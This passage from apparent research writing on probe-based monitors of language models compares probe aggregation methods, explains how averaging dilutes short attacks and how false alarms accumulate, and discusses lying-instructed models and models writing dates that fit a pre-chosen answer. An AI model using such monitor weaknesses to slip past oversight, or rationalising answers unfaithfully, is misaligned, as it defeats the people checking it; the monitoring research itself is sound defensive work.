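|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% |
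| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 82.1% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Averaging the monitor's scores over the whole prompt dilutes a short attack until it disappears. Taking the maximum score catches the attack, but every additional token is another chance to exceed the threshold by accident. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 59 percent of the time. Averaging over short windows avoids both problems. Training on long prompts also works, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold.

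A number monitor that reads only at names avoids dilution, but its false alarms still accumulate. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per comparison, a conversation with 20 correct comparisons has a 64 percent chance of at least one false flag. The developer would need to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate per conversation or use a second check. Earlier text in the conversation can also change the activation at a name, so the calibration data should include names that appear late in long prompts.

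### Other layers, instructions and model versions

A direction fitted at one layer may not work at another, and how it changes between layers can depend on the instructions. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared the direction from false to true statements when a model was told to be honest and when it was told to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and almost opposite by the late layers. The pattern also appeared when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint.

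The late direction may partly encode the model's next word. A model told to lie answers "False" to a true statement, so a direction that encodes the next word would reverse. When Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, both the answers and the directions shifted towards lying. They conclude that the two changes have a common cause, not that the change in direction produces the lie.

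A number monitor should read the years separately from the result of comparing them. If a user asks for the opposite of the true answer, the model may still recall both years correctly in the early layers. The output of a probe for "which person is older" in the late layers could then reverse, even though the model compared the years correctly.

After each model update, the developer should test the probe's accuracy again and repeat the swaps on a fixed set of questions to check whether the model uses the direction. Retraining Duan's probes recovered most of the accuracy they lost after fine-tuning, but accurate readings don't show that the updated model uses the new direction. If the readings remain accurate but the swaps have less effect, agreement between the monitor and the model means less than it did before.

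### When the model writes out the comparison

If the model writes "Cristiano was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987" before it answers, its final answer may depend on the written digits rather than the years stored at the names. Swapping the stored years after the model has written that sentence could then have no effect, even though the model compares the years. The monitor would have to find the written years and test whether the answer relies on them.

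The developer can run this test without a probe by changing 1985 to 1995 in the written reasoning and letting the model continue from that point. If the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", it depends on the written year. Changing 1985 to 1975 instead is a control, because the order stays the same.

Probes can still help check individual steps. The error detectors that Sun and colleagues trained on bare sums were about 85 percent accurate on sums inside written solutions, without further training. The model had to write each step as an equation between angle brackets, which made the equals sign easy to find. Ordinary prose has no such marker, and a comparison may span several sentences.

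Showing that the final answer depends on the written years also doesn't show where those years came from. A model may choose an answer first and then write dates that fit it, as some models seemed to do with film release dates. Changing a written date could still change the final answer, because the written text is part of the model's input. To detect this, the monitor would have to compare the written years with readings taken at the names before the reasoning began.
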